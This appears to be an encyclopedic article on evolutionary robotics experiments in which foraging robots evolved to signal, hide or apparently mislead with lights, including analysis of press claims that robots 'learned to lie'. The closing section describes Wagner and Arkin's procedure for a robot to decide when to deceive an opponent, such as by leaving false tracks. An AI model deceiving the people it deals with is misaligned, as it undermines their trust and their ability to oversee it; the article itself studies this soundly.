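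Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A feeding robot can stay and signal for as long as it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when the crowd around the food blocks the red glow. A robot at the poison loses a point every cycle, so a good forager will leave, and its light will no longer mark the poison.

Yet populations that had settled on warning of poison did not change to the better system. The researchers saw no switch in either direction during the last 200 generations. The reason is that a signal and a response only work as a pair:

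| | Robots approach blue light | Robots avoid blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Robots light up at the food | Light leads others to the food | Light drives others from the food |
| Robots light up at the poison | Light draws others to the poison | Light keeps others from the poison |

A population moving from the bottom right to the top left has to pass through one of the other two cells unless both habits change at once. Suppose a group of identical robots avoids blue light, and a mutation makes them emit it at the food instead of the poison. The first robots to feed now drive away the rest, the group scores badly, and its genome dies out. Changing the response first is no better, because the robots then gather at the poison. Biologists describe this as two peaks with a valley between them. Selection pushes a population up whichever peak it is on, even if the other one is higher.

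The other two cooperative treatments support this explanation. Their poison-signalling populations gained little from their weak warnings, so they had less to lose while the code was changing, and some did switch to signalling at the food during the last 200 generations. In the poison-signalling populations of identical robots under individual-level selection, robots lit up at the poison 18.3% of the time, and three populations switched. In those of unrelated robots under group-level selection, the figure was 24.0%, and one population switched. In the first treatment it had been 82.3%.

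### The result the researchers called deceptive

The fourth treatment, with unrelated robots and individual-level selection, was the only one in which robots did worse with lamps than without them. In all 20 replicates robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, which Floreano and colleagues described as a deceptive signalling strategy. In 17 of the 20 replicates other robots were still attracted to the light after 500 generations, although one would expect them to have learned over the generations to avoid it or at least ignore it.

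The researchers suggested how the attraction to blue light might have begun. In the earliest generations the lamps flashed at random, so once robots gathered at the food, their light helped others find it, and selection favoured attraction to blue light. A robot could then exploit that attraction by lighting up away from the food and drawing competitors off, or avoid attracting them by going dark while it fed.

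Two other results fitted this account. In a separate experiment, whose data they did not publish in the article, the researchers made the lamps flash at random throughout, and the robots evolved to approach blue light. In the main experiment, the attraction to blue light weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light had become less rewarding.

The first half of the explanation, about the cue, is stronger than the second. It depends only on crowding at the food, and the random-flashing experiment tested it directly. The second half requires robots to benefit from lighting up away from the food, and that benefit is indirect. A robot away from the food is not feeding, so attracting a competitor brings it no immediate loss or gain. It gains only if it later reaches the food and finds a space that the competitor would have filled. With eight places for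 ten robots, keeping two away would be enough to end the shortage. But the article does not compare the scores of robots that lit up away from the food with the scores of others in their groups, so it is hard to say whether the senders gained anything, which even the loose definition of deception requires.

The measure of signalling strategy also does not show exactly what the robots were doing. A robot could score −0.5 by being lit all the time at the poison and half the time at the food, which would advertise the wrong place. It could also score −0.5 by being lit half the time at the poison, as a randomly flashing robot would be, and never at the food. In that case it would only have stopped giving away the food's location.

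The 4.7% drop is measured against robots that saw no blue light, which is the kind of comparison the strict definition requires for receivers. But it is an average over groups in which every robot was both a sender and a receiver, so it does not show which robots lost or whether following a misplaced light caused the loss.

It is also unclear whether anyone saw this behaviour on physical robots. Floreano and colleagues published a photograph of real robots glowing blue around the food, as the cooperative populations did, but they did not say which treatment produced the controllers in their hardware demonstration.

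The robots' continued attraction to the lights is the hardest part to reconcile with deception. If the lights had mostly led away from the food, robots that ignored them should have outscored robots that followed them, and 500 generations is a long time for selection to act on eight weights. When Mitri described the experiment again in her thesis, she kept the numbers but no longer called the strategy deceptive. By then she and her colleagues had gone back to the unrelated robots and concluded that these robots were mainly hiding information.

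## The 2009 reanalysis: hiding information rather than lying

The unrelated robots in the 2007 study still approached blue light after 500 generations, although their groups foraged worse with lamps than without. Mitri and colleagues tried to explain this in 2009 with two experiments that used the same kind of robot and the same way of choosing parents. The researchers bred 20 separate populations in simulation for each experiment.

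Their explanation was that the lights had not been misleading overall. Robots at the food had evolved to keep their lamps mostly off, but there were so many of them that the little light they gave off was still a weak sign of where the food was, which meant that approaching light was not a mistake.

### What random flashing gave away

In the first experiment, the robots had no control over their lamps. At each time step, every lamp had a one-half probability of being on, wherever its robot was. Only the robots' movements, including their response to blue light, could evolve. Floreano and colleagues had mentioned such an experiment in 2007 without publishing the data.

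From the third generation on, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena, because robots that found the food stayed there. After generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to blue light for the rest of the experiment.

Mitri and colleagues measured attraction with the half-second test from 2007, in which each robot starts near a stationary, lit robot. A robot's score is its approaches minus its retreats, divided by the number of tests, so it ranges from −1 to +1. The average between generations 9 and 500 was 0.2, or 20 more approaches than retreats per 100 tests.

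The lamps in this experiment provided only a cue, and all the information came from the robots' positions. Mitri describes this as a side effect of the arena's layout and the robots' vision, which the team simulated to match the real machines, not because anyone expected them to affect communication. In an abstract signalling game, where a sender picks a symbol and a receiver reacts to it, senders don't gather anywhere, so they can't reveal information that way.

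### Measuring how much a light reveals

To track what happened when the robots' use of their lamps could evolve, the researchers measured how much information the light gave a searching robot. They used a measure from information theory, where entropy is the uncertainty of an outcome.

Each robot's camera divided its view into four quarters. At every time step until the robot reached the food, the researchers ranked the quarters from the one with the most blue light to the one with the least, and noted the rank of the quarter that contained the food. This gave four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, where *p*₁ is the share of time steps in which the food was in the brightest quarter. Their entropy is

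*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the food is equally likely to be in any of the four, *H* takes its largest value, ln 4, or about 1.39. If the food is always in the same rank, *H* is zero. The information index is the fraction of the maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4

Suppose the brightest quarter contains the food 52% of the time and each of the others 16%. The first term is 0.52 × 0.654, or 0.340, and the other three are each 0.16 × 1.833, or 0.293. *H* is then 1.22, and *I* is (1.39 − 1.22) / 1.39, or about 0.12.

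| Where the food is (brightest quarter first) | *H* | *I* |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 52%, 16%, 16%, 16% | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

In this example, even with an index of only 0.12, a robot that heads for the brightest quarter is right about twice as often as one that guesses.

The third row shows a limitation of the index. If the brightest quarter never contains the food, a robot can rule it out, so the light is informative even though following it leads the wrong way. *I* measures how predictable the relation between light and food is, so a population of consistent liars could score higher than one that gave the food away by accident. Distinguishing the two also requires looking at how the robots respond. Where light consistently points away from the food, selection should favour robots that avoid the light.

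### When the lamps could evolve

In the second experiment, a robot's genome also determined when its lamp lit up, as in 2007. Most of the changes came within the first 50 of the 500 generations.

| Generation | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots light up about half the time everywhere, as one would expect of random controllers |
| 16 | Information peaks at *I* = 0.12 |
| After 22 | The light carries significantly less information than in the random-flashing experiment |
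| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising and begins to fall |
| 46 | The steep fall in information ends |
| After 52 | Robots light up significantly less at the food than at the poison |
| 200 | The decline in attraction ends |

For the first 16 generations, the robots evolved as they had under random flashing. They got better at finding the food, and more of them gathered there with their lamps still flashing, so the light became a better guide to it. More robots then crowded around the food, and those that stopped flashing while feeding kept their places more often and left more copies of themselves.

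The robots' attraction to the light kept rising for 20 generations after the information it carried had peaked. One would expect this lag if robots were adapting to how useful the light had recently been, since a habit of approaching light takes generations to spread and to fade. In the random-flashing experiment, where the light stayed informative, attraction did not fall.

But neither quantity fell to zero. Information settled at a low level after about 50 to 100 generations. The robots' attraction to blue light averaged 0.06 between generations 36 and 500, or six more approaches than retreats in 100 tests. That was less than a third of the attraction in the first experiment, though it was still significantly above zero in every generation.

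These results help to settle whether the 2007 robots signalled in the wrong place to mislead others or just stopped signalling at the food, which the earlier measure of signalling could not show. Mitri and colleagues reported separately how often robots lit up at the food, at the poison and in the rest of the arena. They found that lighting decreased generally, and most steeply at the food, where robots ended up lit only about 12% of the time. If the robots had evolved to lure others away, one would expect them to have lit up elsewhere more often than at the start, when they were lit half of the time.

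### How dim robots can outshine brighter ones

Light could still reveal where the food was, even though robots lit up less there than anywhere else. A searching robot sees the combined light of all the robots in one direction, and most of the robots were gathered around the food, on paper that covered only 2.4% of the arena.

Suppose a robot is searching while six others are at the food, each lit 12% of the time. The other three are each lit 30% of the time, and there is one in each of the remaining quarters of the robot's view. On average, more lamps are lit away from the food (0.9) than at it (0.72), but the 0.9 is split between three directions, at 0.3 each. If the robot picks the brightest quarter, ignoring distance and breaking ties at random, it picks the one with the food 44% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

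With the three scattered robots still lit 30% of the time, changing the lamps at the food has the following effect:

| How often each robot at the food is lit | Average lamps lit at the food | Food is in the brightest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 12% | 0.72 | 44% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 24% |
| Never | 0 | 9% |

At 5%, the light is practically useless as a guide to the food. The robots at the food can reduce it to that level without going completely dark. If they do go completely dark, the only lights left are away from the food, and selection should then favour robots that avoid blue light. A feeding robot would gain by switching its lamp back on, because the light would drive competitors off. In this example, at least, complete darkness at the food would not last unless the lamps elsewhere went dark too.

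### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri and colleagues point out that a rodent can only partly suppress the noise it makes on the forest floor, but the robots could stop signalling entirely. Their cameras measured only red and blue light, so a robot with its lamp off gave off no light that others could home in on. One negative weight in its controller was enough to turn the lamp off at the food. Physical limits therefore don't explain why some lamps stayed on.

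Mitri and colleagues attributed the persistence of some signalling to selection against it weakening as more robots went dark. When light is a good guide to food, robots are strongly attracted to it, so a robot that lights up while feeding draws competitors, and selection against lighting up is strong. As robots go dark, light becomes a poorer guide and attraction to it declines, so a robot that still lights up at the food draws fewer competitors and loses less. Eventually selection against the light is only strong enough to offset the mutations that keep turning lights back on.

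Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lighting up at the food lowers a robot's score by 0.010 when average attraction is 0.2, and that the loss is proportional to attraction. At an attraction of 0.06, the loss would be only 0.003. Scores in Mitri's thesis run from −1 to 1, and even robots with the most successful response to light averaged 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A loss of 0.003 would hardly affect which robots were among the best 200.

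The mutation rate, meanwhile, stayed the same. The lamp depended on 11 weights of 8 bits each, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping whenever a genome was copied, so about 59% of new robots had at least one mutation that affected their lamp. Most of these mutations would have changed little, but some would have turned a dark robot into a bright one.

To test the explanation, the researchers estimated the strength of selection in each generation by correlating how much each of the 1,000 robots lit up at the food with how well it scored. Selection against lighting up was stronger when attraction to blue light was higher, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the two averaged 0.13 and was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 populations. The feedback the researchers describe fits the order of events well, but this direct evidence for it is modest.

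In another experiment, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination by a factor of 100 from generation 250 onwards. They could not do so earlier because the populations did not yet have enough variety to evolve good foraging. The article's main text gives the change in mutation rate as 0.1 to 0.001, but Mitri's thesis gives it as 0.01 to 0.0001. The thesis is probably right, because the article's methods section gives the normal rate as 0.01 per bit.

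Robots at the food were now lit 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation had caused some of the remaining light. Yet neither information nor attraction changed significantly. Mitri and colleagues explain that robots with fewer harmful mutations also foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food. Although each was lit less often, together they revealed about as much information as before.

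A reduction of a third is small for a hundredfold cut in mutation. In the simplest genetic models, the frequency of a harmful trait is roughly the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against it, so with constant selection the light should have almost disappeared. It persisted, which is consistent with selection having weakened too, though 250 generations may also have been too few for weak selection to remove it. The populations may also have differed widely. The standard deviation of the light was 0.24, three times the average, which suggests that most populations were nearly dark at the food while a few were still bright, and those few could have kept the average level of information up.

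Mitri drew the more general lesson in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009), a PhysOrg news feature, that evolutionary processes "do not necessarily lead to 'optimal' solutions". Someone calculating the best strategy for a feeding robot would have concluded that it should stay dark, and would not have predicted that robots would still emit some light near food and that others would follow it. She suggests in her thesis that policing in animal societies may work similarly. If punishing cheats makes cheating rare, there is less to gain from punishing, and a little of both may persist.

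### Bright robots, dark robots and robots that ran away

Robots varied widely in how often they lit up near the food, so averages describe these populations poorly. Mitri and colleagues examined every robot in the last ten generations of all 20 populations, 200,000 in total. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near the food, but 11.2% were lit there more than half the time. A minority of robots therefore produced much of the light that revealed the food's location.

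Responses to blue light also varied widely. About a third of the robots (32.6%) had scores indicating that it repelled them, while 36.1% were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. Some of the robots with negative scores were probably indifferent. The score comes from 100 short tests, and an indifferent robot's approaches and retreats nearly cancel out, so its score will often be slightly below zero by chance. The standard deviation of 0.16 still looks too large for chance alone.

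Weak selection explains this variety too. If the light is a poor guide to where the food is, a robot that ignores or mildly avoids it does about as well as one that approaches it, so all three kinds reproduce. The researchers checked this against the random-flashing experiment, in which the light was more useful and selection on the response should have been stronger. Responses in that experiment varied slightly less, with an average standard deviation within populations of 0.13 instead of 0.15. The difference is statistically significant.

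Biologists expect weaker selection to leave more variation, but studies of real organisms had not confirmed this, possibly because they could only estimate the strength of selection indirectly. Mitri and colleagues suggest that the same process may help explain why animals with conflicting interests vary so much in how they signal or hide. They give the example of moth camouflage, whose many colour forms have puzzled naturalists for centuries. The robot experiments show that such variety can arise this way, but they don't establish that it did in moths.

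### Accounting for the 4.7% loss

Groups with lamps scored 4.7% lower than groups without them, which is strange if the light still helped slightly in finding food. Mitri addressed this in her thesis by comparing the robots' scores with their responses to blue light.

Robots with a mild attraction of 0.09 had the best average score, 0.29. Those with responses between −0.29 and 0.37, which made up 97.7% of the total, did not score significantly lower. The other 2.3% had extreme responses and averaged only 0.01, about what a robot would get by finding nothing. Mitri concluded that these few robots accounted for the loss.

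An extreme response to blue light could ruin a robot's foraging. A robot that chases every blue light will follow companions that are lost, and one that flees every blue light may be driven from the food whenever a neighbour's lamp comes on. In groups without lamps, the same weights would do no harm because the robots would see no blue light.

However, these robots, 2.3% of the total, account for only about half of the 4.7%. Even if they had all scored zero, the average score would have fallen by only 2.3%, and they averaged slightly more than zero. The rest may have come from the other 97.7%, since a difference too small to be significant for any one response could still add up over nearly all the robots. Some of it may have had nothing to do with following lights, for example if robots that reached the food sooner spent more time pushing one another.

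Still, robots that were slightly attracted to the lights had the highest average performance, and strongly repelled robots were among the worst. Misleading lights would not produce this pattern, because if most lights had led away from the food, the robots that avoided them should have done best.

### Whether this counts as deception

Mitri concludes in the thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. She compares them to animals that do not call when they find food, and to prey that blend into their surroundings. Dawkins and Krebs had led biologists to expect deception wherever interests conflict, but she takes the robots as evidence that other outcomes are possible. *The evolution of communication in robots*, her later summary on her laboratory's website, also describes robots that suppressed inadvertent cues and does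 not mention deception.

The verdict holds up fairly well under the strict definition, which requires a signal to have evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than if they had perceived nothing. Information stayed above zero, the robots stayed attracted to blue light on average, and those with a mild attraction did at least as well as those that ignored it. The main evidence against the verdict is the 4.7% loss, which shows that the average robot did worse in a population with lamps. But most of its companions were hiding, and the few robots that clearly suffered had responses that would have been harmful around almost any lights. A cleaner test would put robots that cannot see blue light into the same evolved groups and compare their scores with those of their companions.

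The lights do fit Mitri's definition of an unreliable signal, since they told receivers less than random flashing would have.

The loose definition, a false communication that tends to benefit the sender, is harder to rule out, though the robots' main strategy doesn't meet it. A robot that went dark at the food benefited, but its dark lamp indicated nothing false. Hauser would count silence as deceptive where an animal of that species would normally call. By that standard, the first robots to go dark might have qualified, because most of the others were flashing at the food. By the end, most robots never lit up there, so staying dark was normal and didn't meet Hauser's standard.

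Robots lit up more at the poison than at the food, which in a sense sent a false signal to any robot attracted to blue light. This would be deception only if the sender also benefited. The researchers found that selection favored staying dark at the food, but they did not publish a similar measure for the poison. The difference between the two places could have arisen just because robots had more reason to go dark at the food, while the lights elsewhere were left over from the random flashing of the first generations. Some individual robots may well have benefited by drawing competitors away, but the evidence shows only that hiding spread, not that luring did.

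### Robots that "learned to lie"

Floreano and colleagues had themselves called the robots deceptive in 2007, so newspapers and magazines did not invent the idea. But the press claimed more than the experiments could support, even after Mitri and colleagues had described the behaviour as suppressing information.

MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive*, a column about the 2007 experiments, described clans of robots that shared genes and helped one another find food. It said that when the experimenters introduced outsiders with different genomes, clan members sometimes blinked their lights far from the food to draw the strangers away. No such experiment appears in the 2007 article. Each group consisted of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and the robots could not have recognised a stranger because every blue light looked the same to them. The column seems to have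 combined the helpfulness of the identical robots with the unrelated robots' use of lights away from the food.

The terms "cheaters" and "heroes" come from Abrams (2008), *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, a short item in Discover magazine. Abrams describes cheaters as lighting up to tell the others that the poison was food, while going to the food themselves and eating without lighting up. The description of their behavior at the food fits most of the unrelated robots well, but the claim about false signals at the poison is doubtful. A robot couldn't be at the poison and the food at the same time, and it lost points at the poison like any other robot there. A controller could produce both behaviors at different moments, but neither article shows that robots gained by lighting up at the poison.

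Robots in some populations lit up at the poison as a warning. Abrams writes that these heroes "signaled danger and died to save other robots", but no robot died. Every trial ran its full minute, and poison took away a point per time step whether a robot's lamp was on or off, so the warning itself didn't lower the robot's score. In a group of clones, the robot that warned and the robots that benefited also had the same genome, so there was no separate lineage to sacrifice. Floreano may have encouraged the comparison to self-sacrifice. Abrams quotes him likening the robots to an animal that cries out at a predator and gets eaten while the others escape, something he had never expected to see in robots.

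The 2009 article set off a second round of stories. Popular Science (2009) wrote that robots "designed to cooperate" had learned to lie to hoard a resource, but the experimenters selected each robot for its own score, so it had no reason to cooperate with unrelated competitors. The magazine also said the 1,000 robots were in 10 groups, when there were actually 100 groups of 10. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* reported that the robots had evolved to deceive each other about the food. EPFL's *Online article on Technology Review*, a notice from the institute where Floreano and Mitri worked, directed readers to another piece about robots evolving "the ability to deceive".

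Yong (2009) was more careful in his National Geographic article than in its headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. He explains how robots crowding around the food revealed its location, why robots became "more secretive", and how selection weakened as the lights became less informative. But he treats concealing and deceiving as the same thing, so a reader could easily think the robots sent false signals.

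Nearly a third of the robots evolved to avoid blue light. Avoiding it had come to reduce their fitness so little that selection no longer removed the weights that produced the behavior. Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* reported that a few robots avoided the light "on the principle" that a flashing robot must be far from food. The robots had no such principle, and this smaller error shows how readily people attribute purposes to such machines.

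## How kinship among robots affects the reliability of their signals

The 2007 experiment compared groups of identical robots with groups of unrelated ones, but most animal groups fall between these extremes. For *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller bred foraging robots at five levels of relatedness and measured how reliably their blue lights indicated where the food was. The lights were generally more reliable in groups of closer kin. Mirolli and Parisi had seen a similar trend in 2005 among software agents that lost nothing by signalling honestly, whereas robots that did so risked losing their places at the food.

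### Groups of partly related robots

Each group had eight robots instead of ten, because eight allows roughly evenly spaced levels of relatedness. The food was also smaller, with room for only six robots. At every level of relatedness, the researchers selected robots by their individual scores. They bred 30 separate populations per level for 500 generations, all in simulation.

In these experiments, relatedness (*r*) is the probability that a robot perceiving a signal is a clone of the robot that sent it. Suppose a group contains six robots with the same genome and two that each have a unique genome. The sender is one of the six with probability 6/8, and five of the seven other robots are then its clones. The other two robots have no clones, so *r* is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54.

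| Copies of each genome in a group of eight | Calculation | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No clones | 0 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 3/8 × 2/7 + 3/8 × 2/7 + 2/8 × 1/7 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 6/8 × 5/7 | 0.54 |
| 7, 1 | 7/8 × 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 8 | All clones | 1 |

These values are averages. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, the outsider has no kin. But the robots couldn't tell clones from outsiders, and a genome that belonged to an outsider in one generation might be shared by seven clones in the next. Robots with that genome had to signal the same way in both cases, so average relatedness should be the relevant measure.

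### Measuring reliability

The reliability index, *R*, ranks the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light they contain. It works like the information index *I* from 2009, but leaves out the moments when the robot sees no blue light.

Suppose a searching robot sees blue light half the time. When it does, the brightest quarter contains the food 70% of the time and each of the others contains it 10% of the time, which makes *R* 0.32. When it sees no light, the ranking is arbitrary and the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. Over the whole search, the food is in the top-ranked quarter 47.5% of the time and in each of the others 17.5% of the time, so *I* is only 0.08.

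If all the robots in this example kept their lamps off more often, *I* would fall because the searching robot would have to guess more often. *R* would stay the same as long as the remaining lights were as good a guide as before. For groups of clones, Mitri gives an average of 0.36 for *R* and 0.16 for *I*.

*R* is therefore closer to a measure of honesty, but like *I*, it would also rise if the lights consistently led away from the food.

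### More kinship, more reliable lights

Across the 150 populations, relatedness correlated with both reliability (0.58) and foraging performance (0.64). Mitri's thesis, which used 20 populations per level and rank correlations, gives 0.59 and 0.76. Robots in more closely related groups lit up more at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere, so their higher reliability came from lights that led to the food.

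Performance rose significantly between relatedness levels of 0 and 0.75, but did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1. Hamilton's rule may explain this. In the arena, the harm a robot risked by lighting up varied, since doing so is harmless when there are two robots at the food but may lose the robot its place when there are six. Selection would therefore favor honesty in more situations as relatedness rose, until it did so in nearly all of them. If the harm to the signaller and the benefit to others were always the same, selection would start to favor honesty at a single level of relatedness, and any further increase would make no difference.

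Mitri and colleagues did not measure these costs and benefits, so their experiment supports Hamilton's prediction that higher relatedness favours altruism but does not test how much relatedness is needed. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule more directly with simulated foraging robots, for which they could control the costs and benefits of helping, but they did not study signalling.

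### Robots that could not see the lights

An experiment by Mitri and colleagues suggests that kinship improved foraging mainly through the robots' lights. Relatedness also changed genetic diversity, which could have affected foraging without any signalling. A population with no clones had 800 different genomes, while a population of all-clone groups had only 100. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers bred robots that were blind to blue light. How they used their lamps could still evolve, but no robot could respond to the light. Among these robots, the correlation between relatedness and performance was only 0.12 and not statistically significant.

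The blind robots also provide a baseline for the unrelated robots. No robot could see the blind robots' lamps, so selection could not shape their light, and it was only a cue. Unrelated robots that could see blue light evolved lights that were significantly less reliable than those of the blind robots. If the blind robots' light is treated as equivalent to random flashing, the unrelated robots' lights fit the definition of an unreliable signal.

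The unrelated robots also foraged significantly worse than blind ones. Mitri and colleagues attribute both this and the lower reliability of the signals to selection against revealing the food. That explains the lower reliability, but it can't fully explain the worse foraging. The blind robots never saw the light, so if the sighted robots had only lost the information in it, they should have done about as well. Responding to blue light must have harmed at least some of them. The 4.7% loss in 2007 raised the same problem, which Mitri had attributed to a few robots with extreme responses to light.

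### Why counting signals does not measure honesty

Biologists can rarely see what an animal perceives, so they often use the amount of signalling as a stand-in for its reliability. The robots show how badly this can fail. Relatedness had no significant correlation with how much the robots lit up overall, because closer kin lit up more at the food and less elsewhere. Mitri and colleagues also compared the 30 populations at each level of relatedness:

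| Relatedness | Correlation of performance with amount of light | Correlation of performance with reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | Not significant |
| 0.25, 0.54 and 0.75 | Not significant | Above 0.6 at each level |
| 1 | +0.88 | Above 0.6 |

Populations of cloned robots that emitted more light foraged better, because they emitted most of it at the food. Among unrelated robots, the populations that emitted more light foraged worse.

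Kinship can also either reduce or increase signalling in animals. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely when they share a nest only with siblings, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Biologists interpret both as honesty among kin. A begging chick takes food from its nestmates, whereas a calling squirrel mostly benefits others.

Lower relatedness can either increase or reduce signalling. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes a model by Brown and Johnstone in which bacteria release signal molecules and respond to them by making substances that benefit the whole group. Close kin signal at a low, steady level, which the review calls a "conspiratorial whisper". As relatedness falls, signalling first increases, because a cell can gain by pushing its neighbours to contribute more, and then declines.

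In a further experiment, Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points from a robot for every time step its light was on, while a time step at the food still earned it 1 point. Reliability and performance still rose with relatedness. The amount of light was now a somewhat better guide to performance. The two correlated positively at the three highest levels of relatedness, but still negatively at 0 and 0.25.

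Mitri and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that reliability went with good performance whether or not robots were penalized for producing light. With the penalty, the correlation at a relatedness of 0.25 was −0.35 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment also did not test the handicap principle, since the penalty was the same for honest and misleading lights.

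### Same kinship, different histories

Relatedness, with a correlation of 0.58, accounted for about a third of the variation in reliability between populations. Some of the rest may be due to chance events early in a population's evolution, which also seemed to determine whether the robots in the 2007 experiment lit up at the food or at the poison.

Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (2012), studied how signaling evolved in 20 populations of simulated robots. Each group had 20 clones, so kinship within it was always at its maximum. There was no poison, and robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it. Their lamps could shine blue or green.

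After 1,000 generations, robots in all 20 populations used one of the colours to mark the food, and showed that colour for 86% of the time they spent at the food. In 11 populations this was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also showed the second colour when away from the food, in effect signalling that there was no food where they were.

The two kinds of population diverged within the first ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the food signal soon became more common than the second colour, which had nearly disappeared by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the food signal spread more slowly, and robots came to depend on the second colour. When the researchers blocked that colour away from the food, performance fell in every generation after the first. The same change never significantly affected the one-signal populations.

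One-signal robots spent 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% for two-signal robots. The two-signal populations did not switch to one signal, probably for the same reason that the 2007 robots rarely stopped warning of poison.

Wischmann and colleagues then put ten robots from one population into the arena with ten from another, and ran 760,000 such tests in all. The ranking reversed:

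| | Time on food, own population only | Time on food, mixed with another population | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-signal robots | 19.6% | 11.1% | 43.6% |
| Two-signal robots | 16.8% | 14% | 16.1% |

They conclude that efficient communication trades off against robustness to competition, but they do not establish what caused the reversal. The populations may have misread each other's colours. If one-signal robots marked food with blue, while their opponents marked it with green and shone blue when searching, the one-signal robots would head for opponents where there was no food. This could count as deception by Bond and Robinson's loose definition, since the false signal would benefit its sender. It would not be deception in the strict sense, because the blue light evolved among clones that it helped, before they had met any competitor.

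The populations competed only after their evolution had finished. If evolution had then continued in mixed groups, the one-signal robots might have evolved to ignore the wrong colour.

### What robots can show about animals

In *Using robots to understand social behaviour*, Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues (2013) reviewed 52 studies and argued for this kind of research. Robots take up space, block one another's view and have imperfect sensors, which a more abstract model might leave out. For example, rat-shaped robots that moved at random ended up in huddles only because of their body shape and the friction between them, whereas researchers had commonly believed that newborn rats huddle because they are drawn to each other.

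Robots also allow measurements that are hard to make on animals. Calculating *R* requires a record of what each receiver saw at every moment, which an experimenter can read directly from a robot's camera.

The review acknowledges serious limits to this research. A result may be an artefact of the robots with no parallel in nature, and biologists often can't tell whether a robot's controller resembles anything in an animal. Most studies that used only robots did not set out to test a specific hypothesis, and hardly any hypotheses from robot experiments had been tested on living organisms. Mitri and colleagues recommend using robots only where their physical properties are likely to affect the outcome, and comparing the results with data from animals.

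The relatedness experiment is less vulnerable to these objections than the 2009 finding about hidden information, because theory had predicted its result and animal studies had suggested it too. But it is also less informative for that reason. If clones had evolved less reliable signals than strangers, most biologists would probably have suspected the simulation before they doubted Hamilton's rule. The experiment's main contribution was to show the effect where crowding penalised honest signalling, and to measure reliability separately from the amount of signalling.

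The closest test in living organisms is a selection experiment on bacteria, *Conflict of interest and signal interference* (2015). Populations with lower relatedness evolved lower activity in a gene for making a signal molecule, and released less of an enzyme that digests protein. Signalling fell with kinship, much as the robot experiments would suggest. However, the experiment measured how much the bacteria signalled and cooperated, so the reliability of their signals remains untested.

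### From kinship to shared rewards

Later robotics research has mostly built on the Lausanne results without repeating them. For instance, *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) used teams of identical robots and selected them by team score because earlier work had found that these conditions favour communication.

Engineers can also align robots' interests by having them share rewards. Suppose a robot's reward is its own score plus a fraction *s* of its teammate's. An honest signal that loses the sender *c* points and gains the teammate *b* raises the sender's reward if *sb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *s* in place of *r*. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) similarly suggests that communication may benefit from kinship, shared interests or both.

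The relatedness experiment varied genetic similarity and scored each robot individually. Clones have an advantage over robots that only share rewards, because they all have the same controller and a change in how they signal or respond reaches the whole group at once. Teammates with different controllers must develop matching signals and responses separately, even if none has a reason to mislead the others. In the 2007 treatment closest to a shared reward, unrelated robots under group-level selection gained only about half as much from their lamps as clones did.

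In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often, while robots in unrelated pairs helped less than they would have by chance. But even clones do not always evolve to cooperate. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2016), clones could hunt hares or cooperate to catch stags, and populations that started out hunting hares evolved to cooperate in only 4 of 30 runs.

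The good performance at a relatedness of 0.75 also does not show that a team can safely include one selfish robot. In those groups, the one robot that was not a clone of the others had a genome from the same pool, and its descendants might be among seven clones in the next generation. A robot that an engineer trained only for its own reward and placed permanently among seven unrelated robots would not have that reason to signal honestly.

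## Robots programmed to deceive: hide-and-seek, squirrels and birds, 2009 to 2019

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), wrote a procedure for deceiving and gave it to a robot that played hide-and-seek. In the Lausanne experiments, by contrast, nobody decided in advance when a robot should light its lamp. *Acting Deceptively*, which appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011, describes the procedure. Wagner and Arkin had presented part of it at a conference in 2009. Their hider and the Lausanne foragers are the usual examples of robots that learned to deceive, although the hider's programmers specified most of what it did.

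Wagner and Arkin use the running example of a robot at a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can improve its chances by leaving tracks that lead somewhere else. They count this as deception under Bond and Robinson's loose definition.

### Deciding when to deceive

The robot represents a situation as an outcome matrix, a table of what each of two parties gains or loses for every combination of their actions. Wagner and Arkin took the idea from game theory and interdependence theory, which social psychologists use to explain how people's rewards depend on one another's actions.

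Their robot deceives only if the other party's actions strongly affect its result and the two have conflicting interests. A robot gains nothing by misleading a party that can't affect its result, and it has no reason to mislead one whose interests match its own.

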